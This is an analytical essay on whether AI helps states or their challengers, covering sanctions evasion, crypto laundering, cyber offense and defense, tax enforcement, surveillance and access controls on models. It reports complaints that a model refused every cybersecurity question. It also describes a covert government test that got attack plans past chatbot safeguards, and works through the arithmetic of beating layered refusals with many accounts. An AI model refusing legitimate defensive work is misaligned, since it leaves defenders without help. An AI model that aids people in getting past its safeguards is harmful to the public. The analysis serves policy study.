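A shell company exists legally but does little or no real business. Shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding a single building, but a chain of them in several countries can also hide who owns an asset. Each company needs directors, an address, filings and fees, and someone has to keep the paperwork consistent.

Arnold, who used to investigate North Korean sanctions evasion for the UN, says people often get caught because of mistakes in this paperwork. For example, errors in the registration of a ship, the *Koti*, led UN investigators to other evasion networks they had not known about.

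AI could reduce the filing errors that expose a smuggler's network of companies. Suppose a network has 40 companies, and each has a 5% chance of making an error that exposes the whole network. The chance that the network stays hidden is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If AI cuts the chance of an error to 0.5%, the chance of staying hidden rises to about 82%. The smuggler could then use many more layers of companies, since each one would add little risk.

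The use of AI to design ownership chains optimized to hide the real owner remains a forecast. In the summary of *Algorithms of Evasion*, Arnold writes that AI can already do this, but the body of the paper mostly calls it a potential use and describes no network that anyone built this way. The research ended in November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the lack of a case in the paper is weaker evidence now than when Arnold wrote it. Many firms also offer company registration through software connections that an agent could use.

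The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true here, just as it isn't for employees. One AI system that sets up 40 companies might give them similar websites or the same sort of invented director, and an investigator who spots the pattern in one could find the rest. A shell company is also of little use without a bank account, so the owner still has to pass 40 sets of bank checks or have companies share accounts, which creates the links the network was meant to avoid.

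### Moving the money

Criminals already move large sums in crypto-assets, mostly without needing AI. The owner of a crypto wallet controls it with a secret digital key and can make payments without a bank's permission. The payments usually appear on a public ledger called a blockchain, which shows the wallets but not their owners' names. North Korea began laundering money this way around 2016 and has since stolen billions of dollars in crypto-assets, including about $1.5 billion in a single theft in early 2025. Arnold observes that serious enforcement took several years to catch up.

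Much of this money is now in stablecoins, crypto-assets designed to hold the same value as an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Most of the illicit activity identified on blockchains involves stablecoins, according to FATF findings reported by AML Intelligence. US prosecutors say a company making navigation equipment for Iranian military drones used the stablecoin Tether to get around ordinary payment systems.

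Arnold forecasts AI systems that would watch the blockchain and keep changing how they mix one person's money with other people's, so that tracing software can't follow it. FATF imagines criminals running whole laundering operations through AI agents with little human supervision. It lists four scenarios and says that several draw on real cases, but doesn't say which. In one, agents recruit people to lend their bank accounts and then pass millions of dollars a month through online gambling sites. Some of that may well have happened, but FATF doesn't make clear whether AI agents or people with ordinary software did it.

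*Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age*, an October 2026 summit report from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), states that criminals already rent AI agents, along with fraud kits and laundering services. Its executive summary gives no example. In June 2025, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) wrote that the evidence on AI in sanctions evasion was "too nascent to draw conclusions", as Arnold acknowledges.

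A very large number of small payments might hide money because nobody can check them all. Suppose a payment network carries 10 million legitimate small transfers a day, and a launderer adds 2,000. Monitoring software flags 5% of the launderer's transfers and 0.1% of everyone else's, so staff receive about 100 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones. If they can examine 500 alerts a day, they will see about five of the launderer's transfers.

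If a launderer's transfers share a source or destination, an investigator who recognizes one may be able to trace the others on the public ledger. Splitting money into many payments therefore hides it well only if the payments also look unrelated, and the launderer still has to recombine the money before making a large purchase, such as a house. Bullock and colleagues' concern about billions of AI agents is more serious, because if honest agents fill ordinary commerce with tiny transfers, a launderer's payments will be much harder to pick out.

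### Have terrorists adopted "agentic smurfing"?

Police call it smurfing when people split a large sum into small payments to avoid attention. In *Agentic Smurfing*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Alexe (2026) claims that fundraisers for Islamic State's Khorasan branch (ISKP) and for networks linked to Hamas have begun to automate it. In Alexe's account, AI agents create disposable wallets, break donations into small amounts, time the transfers to blend in with ordinary traffic and send them across several blockchains. A $100,000 donation might become 2,000 transfers of $50.

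None of the cases in the article shows an AI agent moving terrorist money. Such a case would be one of the clearest examples of AI helping non-state actors hide money from states.

The data on ISKP hardly fit the description. The blockchain analysis company TRM identified hundreds of transactions linked to the group over a year, ranging from $100 to $15,000, which went through regulated exchanges and individual traders. Alexe puts ISKP's crypto income at $25,000 to $100,000 a month. Even the lower figure, split into $50 transfers, would produce 6,000 transfers a year, each smaller than any TRM found. TRM may have missed many transfers, and good concealment would make it miss more. The claim is therefore hard to disprove, but these data don't support it.

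The Hamas-linked case looks even less automated. US investigators identified 17 wallet addresses that fundraisers had shared in encrypted group chats, traced about $1.5 million through related wallets, and in March 2025 seized roughly $200,000. A system that discarded each wallet after one payment would not have left 17 addresses to share. Alexe describes these networks moving quickly between blockchains, but a person or a simple script without AI can do that.

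The timing also casts some doubt on Alexe's claim that some groups turned to automation after authorities closed the last major mixing services in December 2025. Alexe published the article on January 28, 2026, so terrorists would have had to adopt the new method, and analysts to detect it, in less than two months.

Terrorists may also have little use for automated splitting of payments. The 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall killed more than 140 people, and its crypto funding came to about $2,000, which investigators traced only afterwards. A sender can move that much in one or two unremarkable payments, and their main worry is that someone has already identified the wallet. Automated splitting would be more useful to a drug cartel or a sanctioned government with millions to move.

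The technique is feasible, and some group may already be using it. But the claim that ISKP and Hamas-linked networks were using it at the start of 2026 goes well beyond the evidence.

### Agents with money of their own

Banks have to know who their customers are, but any person or program with the key can use a crypto wallet. Software can therefore hold and spend money without a person approving each payment. An early example was Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey ran on social media. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it a $50,000 grant in Bitcoin. Strangers later sent it a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted, which made its wallet worth millions of dollars on paper, although Ayrey, not the chatbot, still controlled the wallet.

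Developers can go further by locking the key inside a sealed part of a computer chip. The program can then spend money that its developers can't. Someone has to keep paying for the computer, but the program can do that from its own earnings while they last.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind predict that agents will trade with one another on a large scale and faster than people can supervise. They expect this economy to be very "permeable" unless someone designs it otherwise, meaning that money and goods will pass easily between it and the human one. Permeability has an advantage for tax offices, because wealth has to leave the agents' economy before anyone can spend it in the human one, where banks and land registries keep records.

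If an AI agent earns $10,000 by designing logos, it cannot owe tax itself because software isn't a legal person. The tax office instead looks for the person or company that controls the agent or benefits from it. If a designer in Lisbon runs the agent and can withdraw the money, the designer owes the tax, just as a farmer owes tax on milk that a robot collected. But the customer may know only a wallet address, and in that case nobody tells the Portuguese tax office about the designer.

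Payment in kind is harder for governments to spot than payment in money. If an AI agent takes computing time instead of money, many countries still count that as income, but no payment appears on any ledger. Two people would seldom swap services often enough to matter, but agents could do it thousands of times a day.

The hardest case is an agent whose key nobody holds and whose maker is anonymous. It might have token holders who profit when it does well, or nobody at all. In 2023 a US federal court treated Ooki DAO, a crypto trading platform that its token holders ran by voting, as an association that regulators could sue. If a tax office could find an agent's token holders, it might likewise treat them as partners.

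Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of financial services that run on blockchains without a bank or broker in the middle, but there is usually still an operator whom governments could find. DeFi services held $86.6 billion in May 2026, nearly double the figure three years earlier (FATF, 2026). FATF found that many supposedly decentralized services still have central elements (*FATF Warns on Rising DeFi Misuse by Criminals, Urges Global Action*, 2026). About 93% of jurisdictions had not applied FATF's standards to these services. Operators often escape the rules because no government has tried to apply them, which is easier to fix than software without an owner.

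### What stays hard to hide

Physical goods have to pass through a port, a road or a warehouse. AI can write a customs declaration that lists machine tools as textiles, but the container will still weigh as much as machine tools. Similarly, the neural networks that found mines and fishing boats from space could do so because these remain detectable even when their paperwork is false or missing.

Buildings are even easier for governments to find, since they don't move. The French tax assessors who counted doors and windows needed no cooperation from the owner. Machines also use electricity and give off heat. In 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen power. A business that secretly runs large AI models on its own computers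 would have the same problem. If it rents computers instead, their owner knows about it.

Money becomes visible when people want to spend it on ordinary things. El Khoury notes that laundering still depends on banks, informal money changers and cash couriers, however much technology is involved. The ISKP money passed through regulated exchanges for the same reason. Companies that issue stablecoins can also freeze them. Alexe notes that a partnership that includes Tether's issuer reported freezing more than $300 million in criminal funds by late 2025.

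This obstacle would weaken if people could pay their rent and buy groceries in stablecoins without using a bank. AML Intelligence reports that criminal networks have begun to develop their own stablecoins. The networks could use these coins to pay one another, but the coins could not replace banks until businesses such as supermarkets accepted them.

Digital services are the easiest part of the economy to hide from governments. Three people with AI agents can sell software, translations or advice to individuals abroad and take payment in crypto-assets, with no cargo, factory or payroll to inspect. If they live modestly, officials can infer little from their spending either. A tax office would have to learn about them from a payment company, a cloud provider or a foreign government, and how well governments use such information depends on state capacity.

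A government that could no longer track incomes could still tax what it can see, such as land, imports and fuel, but history suggests that this might not raise enough. In the 14 rich countries that Kleven and colleagues examined, taxes typically came to less than 10% of national income until about a century ago, and later rose to between 35% and 50%. Nearly all of the growth came from income, payroll and value-added taxes, which rely on records that firms keep about other people. Taxes on property, imports and particular goods hardly grew as a share of the economy. Governments might have raised these taxes further had they needed to, so the old figure doesn't show the most they could collect. But a state that relied on them alone would probably be much smaller than those in rich countries today.

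## Do states gain more from AI than their challengers?

Governments can use AI to find false tax returns, people who are planning attacks and weaknesses in their own computers. They have more data and money than most of the groups that challenge them. But an attacker often needs to succeed only once, and officials don't always act on the results they get from AI.

### When both sides get better tools

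Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the advantage can shift toward either side, even if neither outspends the other.

One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples is a border wall. A wall along half a border gives little protection, because an invader can go around the end. Building the other half makes it far more than twice as useful. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense might have done noticeably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

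Software flaws follow a similar pattern in their model. Hackers especially value "zero days", which are flaws that neither the software's developers nor its users know about. Suppose a government system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, both at random. The defender has missed a share 1 − *D*/*N* of all the flaws, so the number of usable flaws that the attacker can expect to hold is

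*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds ten at random, the attacker will have about nine that the defender missed. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker will have about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls to about nine again, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Giving both sides better tools helps the attacker until each side can find half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense against drone swarms may follow the same pattern, but that missile defense probably doesn't.

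### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use the same AI system, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Real software changes constantly, and even a security fix can introduce a new flaw, as Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

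In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) doubts that defenders will come close to finding every software flaw, because complex software, at least as developers write it today, has an "effectively inexhaustible" number of them. If that is true, a government might never reach the stage where improving everyone's tools favors the defender.

The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but somebody still has to repair it. If the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds, the attacker can expect to have

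*A* × (1 − *r* × *D*/*N*)

usable flaws, which makes a large difference:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If the defender repairs half or less of the flaws it finds, better tools for both sides always help the attacker. A government with excellent AI and a slow repair process could therefore become less safe as AI improves.

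Many organizations are slow to adopt basic security measures. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Until now, many of them could neglect security because attackers had little reason to target them. Suppose hacking a small town's computers takes $10,000 worth of skilled labor and has a 1% chance of yielding a $100,000 ransom. The expected return is only $1,000, so the attack isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack becomes profitable, even though the town's computers are no weaker than before.

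### Forty-four effects and no single answer

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine existing arguments that hacking favors the attacker, nine that it favors the defender, and 48 other claims about the nature of cyber conflict. Lohn considered how AI might change each one and identified 44 likely effects. Some help attackers and some help defenders, and Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI favors in cyber conflict as a whole.

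Defenders, for example, design their own networks and can monitor them, and an attacker may have to get through several layers of protection. But attackers choose the target and the moment, and they face less bureaucracy. Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and counting the effects on each side would not show which side gains more, because one large effect could outweigh many small ones.

Withers judges that AI helped defenders more than attackers up to 2025, because it can watch a large network around the clock and respond to an intrusion within seconds. Three things could reverse this. First, the best AI results increasingly depend on running a model for a long time, which is expensive. If a thorough search of one program costs $1,000, a government with 20,000 programs needs $20 million to search them all, while an attacker can pick ten and spend $10,000. Second, AI could carry out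 an entire attack without waiting for people, leaving officials less time to react. Third, AI makes mistakes, and these matter more to a hospital that has to keep its computers running than to a criminal who doesn't mind breaking them.

The balance can also differ between kinds of threat. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that a single AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A government can't fix weaknesses in the human body with a software update, so a good record in computer security would be weak evidence of its ability to stop a pandemic.

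### How quickly governments find and patch flaws

By June 2026, British civil servants had used AI at a series of weekly events to search the public code of nine government departments for vulnerabilities. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reports 407 findings. Some would have let an intruder skip a login check or run commands on a government computer. The departments already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place. They fixed all the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable, and found no evidence that anyone had used them.

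The AI cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. Withers's concern about running costs therefore seems less pressing for this kind of search, although the figure excludes staff time and the events covered only public code. Checking the results was a harder problem than cost, because the AI produced possible flaws faster than people could review them. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports a speech in which the National Cyber Security Centre's director of operations said that, before AI, British officials might have needed weeks or months to find some of these flaws.

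A later British project, Dromos, found more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). This is about 72 per department, compared with 45 in the earlier events. The increase could reflect better AI, a wider search or weaker systems. The count doesn't measure how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

The United States has tried to speed up repairs by setting deadlines. In June 2026 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a directive that lets federal agencies postpone low-risk repairs while they deal with the dangerous ones (CISA, 2026). The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports that agencies have three days to fix the most serious flaws. Agencies judge a flaw's seriousness by whether it is exposed to the internet, whether attackers have already used it, whether they could automate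 an attack and how much control the attack would give them.

Choosing a few urgent repairs is sensible when AI finds more flaws than staff can fix. But the directive only sets out what the government wants agencies to do, and isn't evidence that they do it. Three days may also be too long in some cases, since attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into a working attack before users install the fix.

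The US government also wants to coordinate repairs beyond its own offices. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a program to speed up the discovery, ranking and repair of flaws that AI finds (Muncaster 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts said the government's promises were overblown, but that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first (Geller 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). In September, selected agencies could preview a Microsoft tool that uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them (DiMolfetta 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). Automatic testing could ease the shortage of people to check each flaw.

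People outside government can now find software flaws almost as easily. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a website add-on with more than 40,000 users. Otto reported the flaw, but a criminal could have kept it secret. More volunteers will report more flaws, but this helps only if the software's maintainers have time to fix them.

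Some attacks don't require an undiscovered flaw. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak, stolen passwords and no two-factor authentication. The defenders could have prevented this with precautions that long predate today's AI, and even the best flaw-finding model would not have made up for neglecting them.

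### Swimming pools and bogus firms

Tax authorities already use computers to compare tax returns with reports from employers and banks. AI is more useful for finding things that nobody has reported.

The French tax authority uses AI to look for swimming pools in aerial photographs, because a pool raises the tax on a home. By August 2022, a trial in nine French departments had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. An early version reportedly made mistakes about 30% of the time, sometimes confusing solar panels with pools. But owners can't move their pools, officials can check a photograph quickly, and land records show who owns each house.

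Fraudulent companies are harder to deal with. In India, some people register bogus firms that do no business but sell false invoices. A real company can use one of these invoices to claim that it bought goods and deduct tax it never paid. In the 2024 tax-fraud study that Bullock and colleagues cite, Taha Barwahwala and colleagues tried to find these firms by training a machine-learning model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state. Tax inspectors then visited firms that the model had flagged as suspicious.

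The researchers kept a randomly chosen group of suspicious firms off the inspection list for comparison. Although the model was accurate, the inspections did not significantly increase the number of false registrations the department canceled or the amount of tax it recovered. One reason was that the department followed up slowly. Another was that the model was trained on firms the department had already caught, so it may have mostly identified firms that officials would have caught without it.

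A made-up example shows why the second step matters. Suppose inspectors can visit 1,000 firms a year, and half of the firms the model picks are bogus. If the department shuts down only 10% of the bogus firms it finds, it shuts 50. A model that was right 90% of the time would raise that to 90 firms. But if the department kept the old model and shut down half of the bogus firms it found, it would shut 250.

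Other governments should measure the result they want, such as tax recovered, as well as the model's accuracy. A department may need a new rule on who cancels a registration, or a deadline for doing so, more than better software. Bureaucracy slows private firms too, but a fraudster who runs a bogus firm with two friends can change plans in an afternoon.

Acting faster is not always better, however. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to examine, and one of the model's factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents of fraud over more than a decade and made many of them repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model helped direct suspicion at people who could not easily defend themselves,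 though harsh rules and officials who ignored appeals did much of the damage.

### Surveillance and counterterrorism

Intelligence agencies can record far more than their staff can listen to. CSIS describes AI systems that transcribe a phone call, translate it and give it a threat score, and others that follow a vehicle through drone and satellite images. AI can also connect a suspicious purchase in one database with an unusual journey in another. Such connections could be especially useful against lone attackers, because they have no accomplices for an informer to befriend.

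Terrorists are so rare that most people flagged by a detection system will be innocent. In a country with 50 million adults, 100 of whom are planning attacks, a system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 90 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people. If each case took an officer ten hours, the police would need about 300 officers working full-time for a year.

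AI could also investigate the people it flags. If it read their messages and bank records and left an officer only one hour of work per case, 30 officers could handle the whole list. The police would find more of the plotters, but they would also search the private lives of 50,000 innocent people. Until now, a shortage of staff has protected many people from such searches, even where the law did not.

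Officials may also trust the software too much. CSIS warns of automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a computer's answer even when the evidence is weak. Officers have a reason to defer to a high threat score, because they may be blamed for an attack if they wrongly question it but will probably face no consequences for approving an unnecessary search. CSIS recommends independent audits of companies' claims about these systems, along with judicial review.

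In Xinjiang, in western China, officials followed up on most of the flags from a police system that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to identify people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch examined an app connected to the system and found that it flagged lawful behavior, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. According to a leaked government bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps they called training centers and detained another 706 as criminals.

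The Indian tax department had an accurate model but made too little use of it, while the authorities in Xinjiang acted on about two-thirds of the flags within days. A slow bureaucracy lets some guilty people escape, but it also gives innocent people time to object and officials time to have doubts.

### Perfect enforcement

AI could bring governments closer to perfect enforcement, in which they detect and punish every violation of the law. But most laws were written by people who expected police to miss most offenses. If a driver has a 1% chance of getting a £100 fine each time they speed, speeding costs them an average of £1. If software detected every offense, they would pay £100 each time, and a commuter who drifted over the limit twice a day would owe £200 a day. The average punishment for speeding would become 100 times harsher without any vote in parliament. Lawmakers could cut the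 fine to £1, but a government that benefited from the extra income might be slow to do so.

Perfect enforcement could also make bad laws harder to change. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. Carl Winter and Patrick Trevor-Roper, two of the gay men who gave evidence to the government committee that recommended reform, had respected careers and had never been prosecuted. If the police had caught everyone who broke the law, both might have been in prison or disgraced, and the committee would have heard less about the people the law affected.

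Loose enforcement also harms people, because when nearly everyone breaks a rule, the police can choose whom to punish. They may choose members of a minority or people who can't afford a lawyer. A speed camera, by contrast, can fine anyone who speeds, including the police chief. The most dangerous arrangement may be a government that detects every offense but still chooses which ones to punish, because it would have evidence against everybody and could use it only against its critics. Such a government would be well on its way from the narrow corridor to despotism.

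### Weak states and strong states

Any government can buy AI that detects more problems, but only some can act on what it finds. Suppose AI helps two countries each find 4,000 cases of fraud a year instead of 1,000. A government that acts on 80% of cases stops an extra 2,400 a year, while one that acts on 5% stops an extra 150. If fraudsters in both countries have access to the same AI, the first government may keep up with them while the second falls further behind.

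Britain is a strong state that could act on the flaws AI found, because it had staff who understood the code and could repair the serious ones, and procedures for deciding which to fix first. But it depends on tools it doesn't control. Muncaster reports that in June 2026 the US government barred users outside the United States from Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and it was unclear how this would affect the British events. British departments kept searching for flaws with AI, as Project Dromos shows, but a poorer country might have had fewer alternatives.

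Weak states may gain more when their main problem is a lack of information. In 2020, during the pandemic, Togo wanted to send money to its poorest people but had no full register of who they were. The government worked with researchers who used machine learning to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records, and paid people through their phones. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9–35% more than a complete register would have. AI partly made up for decades of missing records, and phone payments meant Togo did not need an official in every village to hand out the money.

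However, people without a phone could not benefit. The same method also would not help Togo collect taxes from people who refused to pay, which requires much more state capacity than sending money to people who want it.

Better records can also be dangerous in a weak state, because a government that falls leaves them to its successor. During the war in Afghanistan, US forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and other personal data to identify insurgents and check the staff they hired. The Taliban captured some of the identification devices when they took over the country in 2021. Afghans who had worked for the old government or its allies feared that the Taliban would use the records to find them.

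## Can dangerous capabilities be restricted without disarming citizens?

Governments and AI companies can also try to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. Most civic uses of AI could continue under such restrictions, because searching a council's contracts or appealing against a parking fine doesn't require help with viruses or hacking. But a volunteer and a criminal can use the same skill to find a flaw in a hospital's website, and some restrictions remove access to a whole model instead of one ability.

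### What a chatbot won't answer

Developers of closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers with separate software, and monitor accounts for misuse. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI sorts biological content into red, yellow and green categories. It blocks requests for help with weapons (red), usually gives only general answers on subjects with both dangerous and legitimate uses (yellow), and answers basic scientific questions (green). These limits should not affect a student who asks how vaccines work, but a virologist who asks about a yellow subject may get an answer too vague to use.

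Suppose an AI company has three layers of safeguards that each stop 90% of dangerous requests and fail independently. One request in 1,000 gets through, so someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes an account after five attempts, each account gives an attacker a 0.5% chance, and the attacker would need about 139 accounts for an even chance. Refusals therefore work much better when the company also watches for repeated attempts and makes new accounts hard to open. The layers would protect less than this if a request that got past one tended to get past the others.

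In GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, US government investigators obtained viable attack plans from each of the four most used chatbots despite their safeguards. The developers replied that they would keep improving safety, and ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four had taken steps to do so since the spring tests. Investigators tested each chatbot only once, so the results can't show how often the safeguards fail.

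Monitoring can catch some of the misuse that refusals miss. ABC News reports that an AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Missiles are hard to build, so the users might have failed even without safeguards. Monitoring can also harm innocent people, since a reporter who asks which explosive the police used on a crowd may look like a suspect, and the company keeps a record that a government could demand.

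### Trusted access

Refusals cause the most trouble in computer security, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* recounts complaints that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused every question about cybersecurity and sent users to weaker models.

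The companies' answer is trusted access. They block most hacking work for the public but relax the filters for people they have checked. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations an early version of its Mythos model, while OpenAI let more people apply and offered stronger tools to those who passed stricter checks (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). By October, Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic describes three levels of access for security professionals and acknowledges that the filters on its public models still block some harmless programming.

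Applicants to OpenAI's program, Daybreak, give up some privacy. The program requires identity checks, continuous monitoring, a binding legal agreement and, since September 2026, a physical security key, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Any adult can apply for the lower level, but OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A bank's security team can meet these conditions easily, but a volunteer who wants to examine a police app in a dictatorship may have no employer to vouch for them and good reason not to leave a record.

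Vetting also turns away honest people by mistake. If 20,000 people apply and 20 of them are criminals, a check that rejects 95% of criminals and 5% of everyone else will keep out 19 criminals and 999 honest applicants. That many mistaken rejections may be acceptable when the tool could be used to shut down a hospital, particularly if rejected applicants can appeal.

Cost can exclude people too. In September 2026, OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits to defenders, including those who could not otherwise afford Daybreak (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). Security companies can also build OpenAI's models into the services they sell, but their customers don't automatically get direct access to the models.

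### When the government chooses the customers

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who could use new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an executive order that created a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The administration also imposed a ban on foreign users that month, and Anthropic complied by taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which cut off Americans as well.

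Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but it said this approval process should not become permanent. More than 30 people from industry and universities had already signed a letter asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, partly because defenders needed AI to repair flaws (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

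By October, the government had still not published its framework for deciding such cases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The NSA, an intelligence agency, has a key role in the testing and wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

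A person rejected by one company can try another, but a government can shut someone out of every leading model at once. A government that can block criminals this way could also block a newspaper that criticizes it. The June restrictions are not evidence that the US government has blocked its critics, but if the rules and the reasons for decisions stay secret, it will be hard to tell whether it ever does.

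### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, therefore proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. The three argue that public release could be worse than theft by a rival power, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

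Supporters of open-weight models argue that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Researchers would find it harder to study how models work, and journalists would lose a way to analyze leaked documents without sending them to an outside company. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says open-weight models also lower costs in many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members have a commercial interest in cheap AI, but a campaign group with no money would benefit from it too.

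The case is especially strong for countries without leading AI companies of their own. In June 2026, a foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access overnight, while one with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity and argues that they are stronger when they work together. Qi Haotian, the Chinese scholar who replied to Chan, warns that focusing narrowly on restriction could widen the technology gap and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up.

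These benefits are a reason to restrict only a model's dangerous abilities, though they don't make an open-weight model with a virologist's expertise safe. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested one way to do this, by removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive retraining and did about as well on other tasks, but they could use dangerous information that a user gave them. The method is less promising for hacking, because a model that programs well already has much of the skill that hacking requires.

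A ban in one country would also have limited effect. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Chinese, so attackers could still have downloaded it if only the United States had banned open weights.

### Tracking chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends treating advanced AI chips rather like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names the buyer, and owners would have to report when they resell or move the chips. Inspectors would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from known points, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers.

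Most of the burden of chip controls would fall on companies with large data centers, since few citizens own thousands of advanced chips. But if chips need regular permission to keep working, whoever grants it can cut off everyone who depends on them. A country that buys chips for its hospitals and tax office might not want to give a foreign government that power.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that tracking computer chips would stop terrorists for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a government can learn who is able to build the world's most advanced model by watching the few largest data centers, but that stopping anyone from having a particular AI capability, such as helping a beginner make a virus, is much harder because the computing power needed for it keeps falling.

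The effect of falling requirements is easy to calculate. Suppose an ability needs *C* chips today, the number needed falls by a factor of *f* every year, and the government monitors everyone with at least *L* chips. Monitoring covers everyone with the ability for

log(*C* ÷ *L*) ÷ log(*f*) years.

If a dangerous capability needs 10,000 chips and the requirement falls fivefold a year, monitoring owners of 1,000 chips or more works for about 17 months. Lowering the threshold to 100 chips, and then to ten, adds about 17 months each time. Each step covers many more people, and by the last one inspectors would be visiting small businesses and university departments.

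Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### Buying time

Toner instead proposes using the diffusion lag, or "adaptation buffer", to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, put new AI defenses into common software and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, they could stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly and build better systems for detecting outbreaks.

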